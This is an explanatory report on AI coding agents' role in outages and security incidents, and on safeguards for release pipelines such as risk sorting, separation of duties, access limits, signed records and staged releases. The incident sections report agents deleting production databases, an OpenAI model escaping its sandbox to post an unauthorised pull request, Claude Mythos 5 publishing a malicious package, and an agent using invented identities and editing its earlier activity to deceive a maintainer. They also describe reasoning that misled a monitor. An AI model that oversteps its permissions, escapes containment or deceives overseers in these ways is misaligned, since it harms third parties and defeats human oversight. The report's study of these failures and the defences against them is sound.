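A team can choose whether to describe its methods in public, but after a serious failure someone usually has to explain what happened. The explanation usually comes from the organisation whose system or agent failed, which knows the most about the cause but also has the most to lose by admitting it. When people blame AI for an incident, they may mean that an agent wrote the faulty code, deployed it, ran a destructive command without writing any code, or gave bad advice to a person who acted on it.

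### Agents with access to live data

Replit runs a service where people build applications by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, its agent deleted a user's production database, the one a running application depends on. Woodruff (2026) notes in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that this happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Hall (2026) reports in *AI code quality* that Replit acknowledged the deletion and that the user's data was recovered, although the application could have been broken in the meantime.

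Code review could not have prevented this, because the agent ran a command directly on the database and it took effect at once, leaving no proposed change to review. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access needed to violate it. Hall traces the failure to poor separation between production and development data. Replit now separates the two by default and keeps the agent away from production data while it develops an application. The operator of the healthcare platform had kept her coding agents behind a similar barrier.

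In April 2026, according to Woodruff, another agent deleted a startup's production database and all its backups with a single command. Backups protect against an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't delete them. The deletion took nine seconds, so a person watching the agent would have had little chance to step in.

### Amazon's outages and the argument about their cause

Amazon and the press disagree about what caused an outage at AWS, the company's cloud computing division. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AWS system had been interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December. According to the news site GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable" because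 engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, not AI error". Someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), and the company said the same mistake could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

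The two accounts are compatible. The excessive permissions made it possible to delete the environment, and Kiro, if the sources are right, decided to do it. An engineer with the same permissions would still have had to choose to delete a working system. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer the explanation that blames permissions, while the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems, which suggests that engineers could previously get such access without a second person's approval.

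The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

In March 2026, the argument resumed over Amazon's retail site. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, counts four high-severity incidents in one week. NDTV, relaying Business Insider's account of internal documents, describes two outages that month:

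- On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. The site produced about 1.6 million errors and lost 120,000 orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was one of the triggers.
- On 5 March, the company lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without going through the formal process for documentation and approval.

For about six hours on 5 March, Amazon shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon attributed the problem at the time to "a software code deployment" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). NDTV does not connect that deployment with AI. In this larger outage, which lost more than 50 times as many orders as the other, a known check was skipped, and any role AI played is undocumented.

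Amazon's retail technology teams discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes the meeting's briefing, which the Financial Times had obtained. The briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that the failures spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards. Roytburg writes that the Financial Times saw two versions, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from one of them before the meeting. Whoever deleted it may have been trying to hide the cause or correcting a careless draft.

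Amazon said in a statement that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that "none involved AI-written code". In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated page on an internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems had allowed an engineer's error to do more damage than it should have. The newsletter Last Week in AWS mocks this distinction, with some justice, because the AI tool's bad advice contributed to the error, even though weak barriers explain how far it spread.

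The statement also addresses a narrower claim than the one in the briefing. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if it contains no AI-written code. Amazon's count of one covers outages that "occurred over the course of a week", whereas the trend in the briefing went back to the third quarter of 2025. Both documents could therefore be accurate. Together they establish that AI advice contributed to at least one of the March outages, but not that unreviewed AI-written code caused any of them.

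### The reported sign-off rule

The Financial Times also reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's technology, was introducing a rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Rogelberg that no such requirement exists, and said in a public statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false.

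NDTV instead reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems whose failure can directly affect customers. Two people have to review each change before it goes ahead, the engineer has to record it in an approval tool, and an automated system checks it against the company's reliability rules. Treadwell said these practices were temporary and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site.

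According to NDTV, the reset applies to changes whether or not AI helped make them. Amazon could therefore have tightened its approvals in March and still truthfully denied having a special rule for AI. It is unclear whether Treadwell also announced such a rule and perhaps then withdrew it.

Requiring sign-off for all changes is probably better than requiring it only for AI-assisted ones, though it gives reviewers more to read. The narrower rule depends on engineers declaring their use of AI, and most agent changes in the public infrastructure code described earlier had no such declaration. It would also have missed the 5 March deployment if no AI was involved.

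### Outages without AI

People now suspect AI even in outages that had other causes. In October 2025, a failure in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services and customers depend on, spread through much of AWS. Hall summarises the published cause as a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of several processes acts first. Automated software that manages DNS, the internet's system for turning names into addresses, erased DynamoDB's address in one region, so other programs could no longer find it. The published explanation does not involve AI-written code.

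On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for its agents and Copilot products, called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents", as quoted in ABP Live's *Microsoft Says Network Upgrade Glitch Caused Outlook, Teams Outage*. Microsoft sells AI agents, so its denial deserves as much caution as Amazon's, but it is easier to believe because Microsoft also explained in detail how the failure developed.

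ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* traces the outage back to a fix that Microsoft prepared in July for the servers that route traffic to its services. The fix contained a defect that could make a server stop responding under heavy load. Microsoft released it in stages over several weeks and found no problems. Its load tests missed the defect because they focused on machines with fewer processor cores, where it does less harm. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble.

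In November, Teams switched some of its traffic to the affected servers while an unrelated problem had nearly 14% of their capacity out of service. The remaining servers received enough traffic to trigger the defect. According to Woodruff's summary of Microsoft's report, traffic moved from the failed servers to the working ones and overloaded those too. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding within two hours, and the outage lasted almost 24 hours. Microsoft's usual methods for undoing a recent change didn't help because the change was months old.

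A staged release can catch only the faults that appear during its stages. In this case, the conditions that exposed the defect arose only long afterwards. A team that relies on staged releases instead of human review would have the same problem with an agent's code.

Woodruff argues that if people's best engineering process let this defect through, producing code faster than anyone can read it will make matters worse. He assumes that people wrote and reviewed the July fix. That is likely, but a statement that agents did not cause the outage doesn't quite establish who wrote the code. He also concedes that nobody can point to an outage caused by AI-written code. The Microsoft case further complicates his argument because, if reviewers read the fix and missed the defect, more reading of the same kind might not have found it.

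### A public post that nobody had authorised

Evidence that agents have released things without permission is stronger, because the organisations running the agents have published the details. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions were to open a pull request on GitHub.

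The model followed the contest's instructions. It was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access, but it spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and opened the pull request. The sandbox had looked adequate partly because earlier models had given up when it blocked them.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite the method. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. A maintainer can refuse to merge a proposed change, but the proposal is already public. The model disclosed a useful training method in this case, but if it had disclosed a password or a customer's records, closing the request would not have undone the leak either.

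OpenAI paused internal access to the model after this and similar incidents. It added tests based on the failures and a monitor that follows a whole session, since a series of steps can have a forbidden result even when each one looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed some earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. These judgements are OpenAI's own, and it doesn't say how many sessions it examined.

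### The package that ran on 15 systems

An Anthropic model released code that ran on strangers' computers. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 was taking part in a security exercise built by an outside company, Irregular, in which it had to find a secret on a fictional company's network. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

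The fictional company's documents included an instruction for new employees to install a package that did not exist. Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, expecting the company's systems to install it. No person approved the code or its publication. As in the attack on AI-recommended package names described earlier, an invented name became a real package, but this time an AI system published it.

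The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to look for malware. The scanner treated packages from the registry as safe to install, so the package could take the company's credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter more of the company's systems. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package, but only after it had spread.

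Anthropic says that it and Irregular should have tested every connection to the internet before the exercise, watched the logs while it ran, and read the records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic found the incident only when it reviewed its records in late July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the same review, Anthropic found two other break-ins by Claude models. It had been able to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

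In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an failure of the models' alignment (their tendency to act as their developers intend). Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew its July view and said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own words. Its researchers restarted the model at different points in the record and made it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's conduct as reckless and its reasoning as biased towards finishing the task.

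This weakens the defense that the model was simply misinformed, but the open connection still mattered. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to attack anything.

According to the assessment, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a session and found that they would have missed this incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. Other monitors, designed to block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. When Sumner's agents translated Bun, the reviewers saw the proposed code but not the writer's reasoning. The PyPI incident is a good argument for that arrangement, since a reviewer that reads the writer's reasoning can make the same mistake.

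### A maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a case in which human review worked. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a security exercise 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

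In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

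Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks it did so because it was pursuing a difficult task, which a configuration error had sometimes made look impossible within the rules. That only partly explains it, since in some runs agents went outside the exercise even though they had the instructions needed to solve it properly. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave the outside world alone, because the need for such an instruction hadn't been clear before.

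AISI noticed the problem later than the maintainer did. The unwanted activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving its systems. It had no monitoring designed to follow the exercise as it ran. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of noticing. It has found no evidence of resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people's vigilance.

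The maintainer's refusal was a success for human review, and a better test than most experiments offer, because the maintainer did not know that an AI system was being tested. But it was one decision by one person, and in the later simulated exercise with GPT-6 Astra, the reviewer approved the malicious code. An AI reviewer with the authority to approve changes would have faced the same pressure, and could also have followed the instructions that the agent left for other AI systems to find.

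### Worms that needed no AI

None of these agents released code that copied itself. The self-replicating Shai-Hulud worm, which spread without using AI, appeared in September 2025 on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. In an alert on 23 September, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that the worm had compromised more than 500 packages.

When a developer's machine or a build server installed an infected package, the worm searched that machine for stored credentials. If it found a developer's npm credentials, it logged in as that developer, inserted itself into their other packages and published new versions. Anyone who installed one of those versions could spread the worm in turn. Each copy followed fixed instructions and did not use an AI model.

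Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, judged with moderate confidence that a language model had helped write one of the worm's scripts, because of its emojis and the style of its comments. If it is right, AI saved the attacker some work but did not change how the worm spread.

Automatic publishing mattered much more. A publishing token is a credential that lets a program, such as a release pipeline, publish a package without a person logging in. Anyone who holds the token can usually do the same. npm accepted the new versions of the infected packages because they came with valid credentials, and no maintainer had to review them or confirm that they were intended. Many projects also accept compatible updates automatically. If the online shop's refund service took every new version of its currency-rounding package, the worm could pass from the maintainer's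 account to the shop's build server without anyone at either end approving it.

Automatic publishing and updating raise the worm's reproduction number, and quick removal lowers it. GitHub, which owns npm, removed the infected packages and blocked new uploads that showed known signs of the worm. GitHub wrote on 22 September that the worm could have enabled an endless stream of attacks if the company and the maintainers had not acted in time. GitHub was assessing its own response, but the claim is plausible given how the worm spreads.

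A second version spread in November 2025. GitHub later described it as harder to detect and more focused on build servers, which store the credentials needed to publish packages. PostHog, a software company whose packages were among the first to carry it, said in a post-mortem that the attackers had obtained its publishing token through an automated workflow that ran on pull requests from outsiders and had access to a secret credential. An attacker opened a pull request that changed a script used by the workflow, and the workflow ran the changed script.

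PostHog never merged that pull request. The harmful code ran before review began, so even perfect review rules would not have stopped it. GitHub guards against the same kind of problem by requiring a person, by default, to click for approval before workflows run on its agent's edits. If a team turns that requirement off, unread code can run even when a person must approve every merge.

### From single cases to a rate

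Outage reports almost never include the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong, which readers would need to calculate a failure rate. Amazon hasn't published how many AI-assisted changes it deployed in the months before March 2026, how many changes people made without AI, or how many of each kind failed. A spokesperson told The Register that the company had "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools", according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, but Amazon supplied no data that outsiders could use to check this.

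The security exercises do report total runs, but their rates differ widely. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about one in 12, and reported that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 were affected. Neither rate is a good guide to ordinary coding. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it was known to have done so, while AISI gave its agents access on purpose and counted a wider range of actions.

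AISI's runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used, so misconduct in one run made misconduct in later runs more likely. The Record reports that AISI has begun searching about 40,000 samples from past evaluations for similar behaviour. That may produce a better estimate of how often it happens in security tests, but not in ordinary development work, such as adding partial refunds to a shop's software.

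Anthropic's first search was careful but missed a set of records that contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else of similar or greater severity. Few companies could examine their agents' work on this scale, and most are not required to publish what they find.

Public databases of AI incidents do not reliably show how many incidents occurred or when. The AI Incident Database (2026) divides Anthropic's July disclosure into three entries, all dated 30 July because the public learned of them that day. A plot of such entries by date therefore partly reflects when companies chose to disclose incidents. The count is also uncertain. One of the three entries, the attack by Opus 4.7, covers four separate runs, so the same events could count as one incident, three or six, depending on whether one counts disclosures,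 entries or runs.

Incident databases can also record a disputed cause as fact. *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and lists AWS among the affected services. Amazon denies both points. Counting the entry as a confirmed failure of unreviewed code would go beyond the evidence.

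Comparing AI-written code with human-written code is harder still. Woodruff cites a tracker with 63 major outages at four cloud providers since 2020. Of these, 19 were in 2026, compared with an average of about seven a year over the previous six years. Most of the outages began with a change to a system. But providers now run more services and make more changes, and the total doesn't show who or what wrote the code behind each failure. It also leaves out changes that caused no trouble, which a comparison would need for both AI-written and human-written code.

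## Safeguards in the release pipeline

Replit's agent could delete a live database because it had access it didn't need. Amazon's retail site lost millions of orders after someone skipped an approval process. Teams can prevent such failures at several points in a release pipeline, and only some of these safeguards depend on a person reading code.

### Sorting changes by risk

A team that can't read every change can decide in advance which ones a person must read. The obvious candidates are changes to login, payments, data deletion and the release pipeline. Mistakes in the first three can be impossible to undo, and a mistake in the pipeline can switch off the checks on every later change.

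Suppose agents propose three changes to the online shop on the same morning:

- One corrects a spelling mistake on a help page. An AI reviewer approves it, and if the correction is wrong, someone can fix it later at little cost.
- One adds partial refunds. It edits the payment code, so it waits for a person, who should ask whether a customer may claim twice.
- One tidies a shared function that turns amounts into text. The file isn't in the payment folder, and all the tests pass. But the refund service uses this function, which now writes 1250 euros as "1,250". The payment provider reads the comma as a decimal point and refunds 1.25 euros.

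Administrators can limit Copilot's approvals by file path. Sorting changes this way works for the help page and the partial refunds but not for the shared function. A program that traces which services use each function would catch that change, but it would also send many harmless edits to shared code for human review.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can accept code changes without human review. Meta introduced it as the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the share reviewed within a day fell. For most changes, RADAR works in three steps. It first excludes certain kinds of code, such as open-source code and code subject to US financial-reporting law. A trained model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, and only changes below a set limit continue. Finally, a language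 model reads the code and can accept the change only if it finds no sign of risk and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Changes that fail any step go to a person.

By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify, while for some trusted automated jobs the safest half do. Meta can accept a larger share from these jobs because each one makes the same kind of edit repeatedly and can be judged by its record. A job qualifies only if it has caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely reverted or rejected its changes. Meta also limits how many changes a job can merge per day and waits before merging so that a person can still object.

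RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects the changes least likely to fail, so these figures don't show that automatic review is safer than human review, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't causal. Selection alone can have a large effect. In their example, a risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged changes then cause incidents less than a thirteenth as often as the flagged ones, even if both groups get the same review. To make a fair comparison, Meta could send a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers instead.

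According to a footnote, experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is more relevant to whether people would have done better, but the paper doesn't give the number of incidents, and judgements made in hindsight by a company's own experts are weak evidence.

In the same example, the score misses 40% of the changes that cause incidents. The language model can also misjudge a change. It treats removing unused code as a sign of safety, but the slow calculation that protects Django's login looks a lot like unused code.

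Sorting each change takes few resources and saves reviewers time, though it's unclear how much. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They probably mean that changes reviewed by people took more than four times as long.

A team can also use AI to direct a human reader's attention. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes a team at Google that attaches an AI-written summary to every change, explaining what it alters, what might break and how risky it is. These summaries should help with large changes. But if one wrongly described the edit to the shop's shared function as formatting only, the reader would have a reason to skip the line that contains the important change.

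### Keeping the author away from the checks

Separation of duties is an old rule in accounting, where the person who requests a payment may not approve it. For software, it means that the author of a change may not approve it or edit the tests and rules used to evaluate it.

GitHub's cloud agent, the version of Copilot that works on GitHub's servers, can write to only one branch and can't mark its pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that approval from the person who requested the work doesn't count towards the required number of approvals. Otherwise, a developer could have the agent write a change, then approve it and put it into use alone. When an agent starts work on a schedule, GitHub treats whoever set up the schedule as the requester.

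These rules prevent self-approval, but they require a second person, whom a one-person project doesn't have. They also don't apply to an agent that submits its work under a developer's name. A second reader can still miss a fault that the author missed, or believe a lie, as the simulated reviewer did in AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra.

An AI reviewer may be less independent than it looks. By default, GitHub's agent has Copilot's code reviewer check its work and tries to fix the problems found before finishing. If an administrator then allows the same reviewer to approve the change, the approval adds little information because the agent has already revised the code in response to that reviewer's comments. A reviewer the agent hasn't consulted would provide more information. Hidden test scenarios also become less informative when agents revise their code after each failure.

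The author may also be able to influence the reviewer's instructions. A team can write instructions for Copilot's reviewer in files such as REVIEW.md, and GitHub says the reviewer reads them from the branch under review, not from the main version. People can therefore try out new instructions before merging them, but an agent working on the refund service could also add a line telling the reviewer to ignore rounding errors, and that line would apply to the agent's own change. A team can reduce this risk by requiring a person to approve any edit to these files.

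Tests and workflow files need the same protection. GitHub tells reviewers to be "especially alert" to changes in the folder that holds a repository's workflows. A rule that blocks the merge until a named person approves is safer, because a warning works only if someone remembers it. Meta goes further in one respect and prevents RADAR from merging the work of any automated job with "test" in its name.

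A team must also control who can overrule a reviewer's objection. According to the newsletter Main Branch, until recently anyone with write access to a GitHub repository could dismiss a review that was blocking a merge. Administrators can now choose who has this power.

### Limiting access and publication

An agent adding partial refunds to a shop's software needs to read the repository and write to one branch. It doesn't need access to the live database, the backups or the shop's account with the payment provider. If its credentials don't give it access to these systems, it can't damage them, whether it makes a mistake, follows an attacker's instructions or disobeys its own instructions. This makes access limits more dependable than most proposed defenses for AI coding tools, which Jha and colleagues found rely on a model's judgement.

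Boonstra describes an accident that code review could not have prevented. A coding agent was running in a mode that approved its actions automatically. It was asked only to create a button for an email agent, but it also clicked the button. Nobody had specified the email agent's address, so the coding agent connected to an old email agent with no safeguards, and fifty colleagues received emails full of invented content. Boonstra's team now has a program check permissions before an agent uses any tool. The team also replaced names and email addresses in its templates with placeholders and removed the old agents.

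Narrow credentials can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs. For example, an agent can write a faulty refund rule with only permission to edit code. Setting up narrow access also takes work, and a task will fail partway through if someone forgets to grant a permission it needs.

Credentials should expire quickly, too. If a password expires after a 20-minute build instead of a year, a thief who finds it the next day can't use it. Main Branch reports that Copilot's command-line tool can now use the temporary token GitHub creates for each workflow run, so developers no longer have to store a personal token. But a worm that runs during the build, as the second version of Shai-Hulud did, can use a temporary token before it expires. The token's permissions then matter more. If it can read code but not publish packages, the worm can't use it to spread.

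Publication deserves a separate human decision because it's hard to reverse, as an OpenAI model's unauthorised pull request and Mythos 5's malicious package showed. A pipeline can hold packages, public pull requests and messages to customers until a named person confirms them. This works only if the agent has no other route to the internet, and both of those models had one.

With this safeguard, a team that publishes once a week has to give one confirmation a week and wait longer to release an urgent repair. The safeguard would be ineffective if it required confirmation too often. On Boonstra's team, developers facing constant small requests began to click "Approve" by reflex. The team responded with quiet hours, which keep such requests out of evenings and weekends, and weekly meetings where developers share what their agents have found, though neither necessarily reduces the number of requests.

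### Keeping records of what the agent did

If the refund service starts paying the wrong amounts, the shop needs to know which agent wrote the faulty change, what the agent was told to do and which checks ran. The shop may be able to use this information to find other changes made with the same model and instructions.

GitHub's cloud agent names itself as the author of each commit and the person who requested the work as co-author. It also links to a log of the session. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the agent has added a digital signature since April 2026, which shows that the commit came from the agent and that nobody has altered it. The "Verified" label that GitHub gives these commits refers to their origin and doesn't mean anyone has checked the code.

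Kainan and Hershman propose a fuller record. For each commit, a program outside the agent's control would collect the logs of every session that affected the commit. It would then create a signed statement listing the models, tools and instructions used, the person accountable for the change, and any reviewers. Before deployment, the pipeline would check the statement against the company's rules and stop any change without a valid one. This check matters most for prevention, because without it the record can only help people explain a failure afterwards.

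A signature shows who produced a statement and that its contents haven't changed. Kainan and Hershman stress that a signature doesn't show whether the contents are true or complete. They cite an independent review of the Hugging Face break-in that found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. A log that relied on the agent's own account could therefore be false and still have a valid signature.

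Another weakness appears in their sample statement, which lists the same person as the owner of the change and its only reviewer. A pipeline that only checked whether the statement named a reviewer would let this change through, so it would also have to check that the owner and the reviewer are different people. Kainan and Hershman describe a design and don't report any results from using it.

Session logs can also reveal problems that aren't visible in the finished code. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends automatic alerts for warning signs such as repeated failed steps or an unusual sequence of tool calls. For example, a log would show that an agent reran a failing test until it happened to pass. But long logs are expensive to store and hard to read. A single session can exceed 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process),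 and a mistake at step 7 may not show up until step 50. Huo and colleagues report that even the best models are only modestly accurate at finding the step where a run went wrong.

### Releasing to a few users first

A staged release tests a new version on real users while limiting how many of them a fault can harm. Suppose the shop handles 2 million requests a day and sends 1% of them, or 20,000, to the new version. If 0.1% of requests normally fail, the team should expect about 20 errors. If a fault raised the rate to 0.3%, the team would see about 60.

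Chance alone would rarely push the normal figure above 30, so a program can treat 60 as a clear warning and restore the old version automatically. The fault would have caused about 40 extra failures in a day, compared with 4,000 if every customer had received the new version.

The method is much less likely to catch rare faults. A fault that affects one request in a million has about a 2% chance of appearing among 20,000 requests. After a full release, it would appear about twice a day, hidden among some 2,000 ordinary errors.

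Some faults cause no errors. An attacker who exploits a security hole may send requests that the service handles normally, and a customer who receives two refunds won't see an error message. To catch the double refund, the shop would have to monitor the total it refunds as well as its error rate. Other faults appear only long after the last stage, as the one in Microsoft's fix did.

Each stage also has to last long enough. In *Governance Models for Agentic Software Delivery*, Kagai (2026) imagines an agent releasing a new payment service during a busy sale. The agent sends 2% of traffic to the new version, monitors it for 15 minutes at a time, and restores the old version if more than 0.1% of transactions fail. At the shop, 2% of traffic would be only about 417 requests in 15 minutes, so a single error would exceed the limit. A sound version with the usual error rate would fail about a third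 of these tests, and a version with three times as many errors would pass more than a quarter of them. Kagai's payment service is busier than the shop, but the example shows why a team should calculate its limits from its own traffic.

Kagai adds two restrictions for the payment service. A person must review the release before more than 5% of traffic reaches the new version, and the agent may not deploy the payment and settlement services at the same time. A program outside the agent enforces such limits, so the agent can't plan around them. The proposal is a concept paper with no measurements.

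Rollback restores the old code but can't undo payments or data leaks that have already happened. It can also fail if the new version has changed the data. For example, if a new version of a refund service stores partial refunds in a format the old version can't read, switching back could cause a second failure. To prevent this, the team has to keep both versions compatible until the release is complete.

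### When software rewrites itself

A system that writes its own new versions has more opportunities to go wrong than one that people update. Tan sets four conditions for such systems:

- A detector must notice when adjusting the settings no longer works and new code is needed. In Tan's example of a cache, it would have to recognise that every available rule for discarding data now performs badly. Tan considers this ability hard to build and too little studied.
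- Every revision must pass verification. This can include tests, replays of recorded traffic and deliberate attempts to make the new code fail.
- The system must keep a verified fallback that doesn't use AI.
- People must decide what the system is for and what counts as correct. An AI process may change how the shop calculates refunds, but not who is entitled to one.

Tan argues that the fallback limits how badly the system can perform, provided it can switch back quickly and the two versions don't corrupt each other's data. The idea comes from safety engineering, where a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complex one.

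But the system switches to the fallback only if something detects the failure. If new refund code pays some customers twice and still passes every check, the system won't switch. The fallback can also become outdated. Once the shop has promised partial refunds, an old version that can refund only whole orders no longer meets the shop's obligations. The team would have to update and verify the fallback whenever the rules changed.

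Tan warns that attackers could send unusual traffic to trigger the detector or influence the code the system writes. In the shop, a fraudster might keep submitting strange refund claims until the service rewrote its checks to accept them.

Tan proposes a definition but doesn't test a system that meets it. Under the proposal, each revision needs a record of the code change, the verification results, the reason for the revision and the retained fallback, in a form that an ordinary code review could check. A person must therefore be able to inspect every revision, though Tan doesn't require anyone to do so.

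### Where a person is needed

A program can do much of the work of safeguarding a release, as long as whoever wrote the change can't influence that program. It can revoke a credential or restore an old version faster and more reliably than someone on call. Other decisions need a person because they depend on what the organisation wants, what losses it can accept and who will be accountable for the result.

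| Safeguard | Needs only independence from the author | Needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Risk sorting | Scoring and routing changes | Choosing which risks matter; judging unwritten requirements |
| Separation of duties | Blocking self-approval; running protected tests | Approving edits to the tests, reviewer instructions and pipeline |
| Access limits | Granting and revoking credentials | Deciding what agents may reach; confirming publication |
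| Records | Collecting and signing logs; blocking changes without them | Answering for the change |
| Staged release | Measuring errors and rolling back | Choosing what to measure and how much harm to accept |
| Tan's conditions | Detecting problems, verifying code and switching to the fallback | Defining purpose and correctness |

A person doesn't have to approve every step. Kagai suggests requiring no approval for releases to a test environment, review afterwards for small releases within agreed limits, and approval in advance for changes that affect security boundaries. Huo and colleagues likewise advise organisations to decide which of an agent's actions need human review beforehand, which afterwards and which not at all. With fewer approvals to give, people have more time to consider each one.

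A person may not need to read the code of every risky change. Human reviewers miss faults, and an AI reviewer that the code's author can't influence may catch textbook bugs just as well. For the shop's shared function, a test against the payment provider's test system would probably be more useful than another reader. But someone at the shop still has to decide whether customers may claim a partial refund twice, because neither a test nor an AI reviewer can set that rule.

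## Laws, standards and project rules on human approval

Laws, contracts and project rules mostly leave an online shop free to decide whether a person must read its refund code. The European Union's main laws on AI and on software security call for human oversight and security testing, but neither requires a person to approve ordinary code before it goes live. Explicit requirements for human approval come from industry standards and open-source projects, and they bind only organisations that adopt the standards and people who want to contribute to the projects.

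### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The developer must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

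These duties apply while a system is in operation, and don't require anyone to read its code before release or approve each of its decisions. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until "at least two natural persons" have separately confirmed it. Natural persons are human beings, so a second AI model wouldn't count. This check doesn't cover the system's code, and it isn't required for police, migration, border or asylum work where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

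Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system that rewrites itself would also have to assess it before putting it on the market, and again after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment. A provider might try to describe a whole process of automatic rewriting as one planned change. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept this, because the more a system is allowed to change, the harder it is to document the changes in advance.

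The Act's introductory notes, called recitals, suggest the opposite. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a law firm's copy of one of them, calls for built-in constraints, where appropriate, that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". An agent that could edit its own tests or release rules would fit badly with that. But recitals guide the interpretation of a law and don't create duties.

### Why the Act leaves out most software

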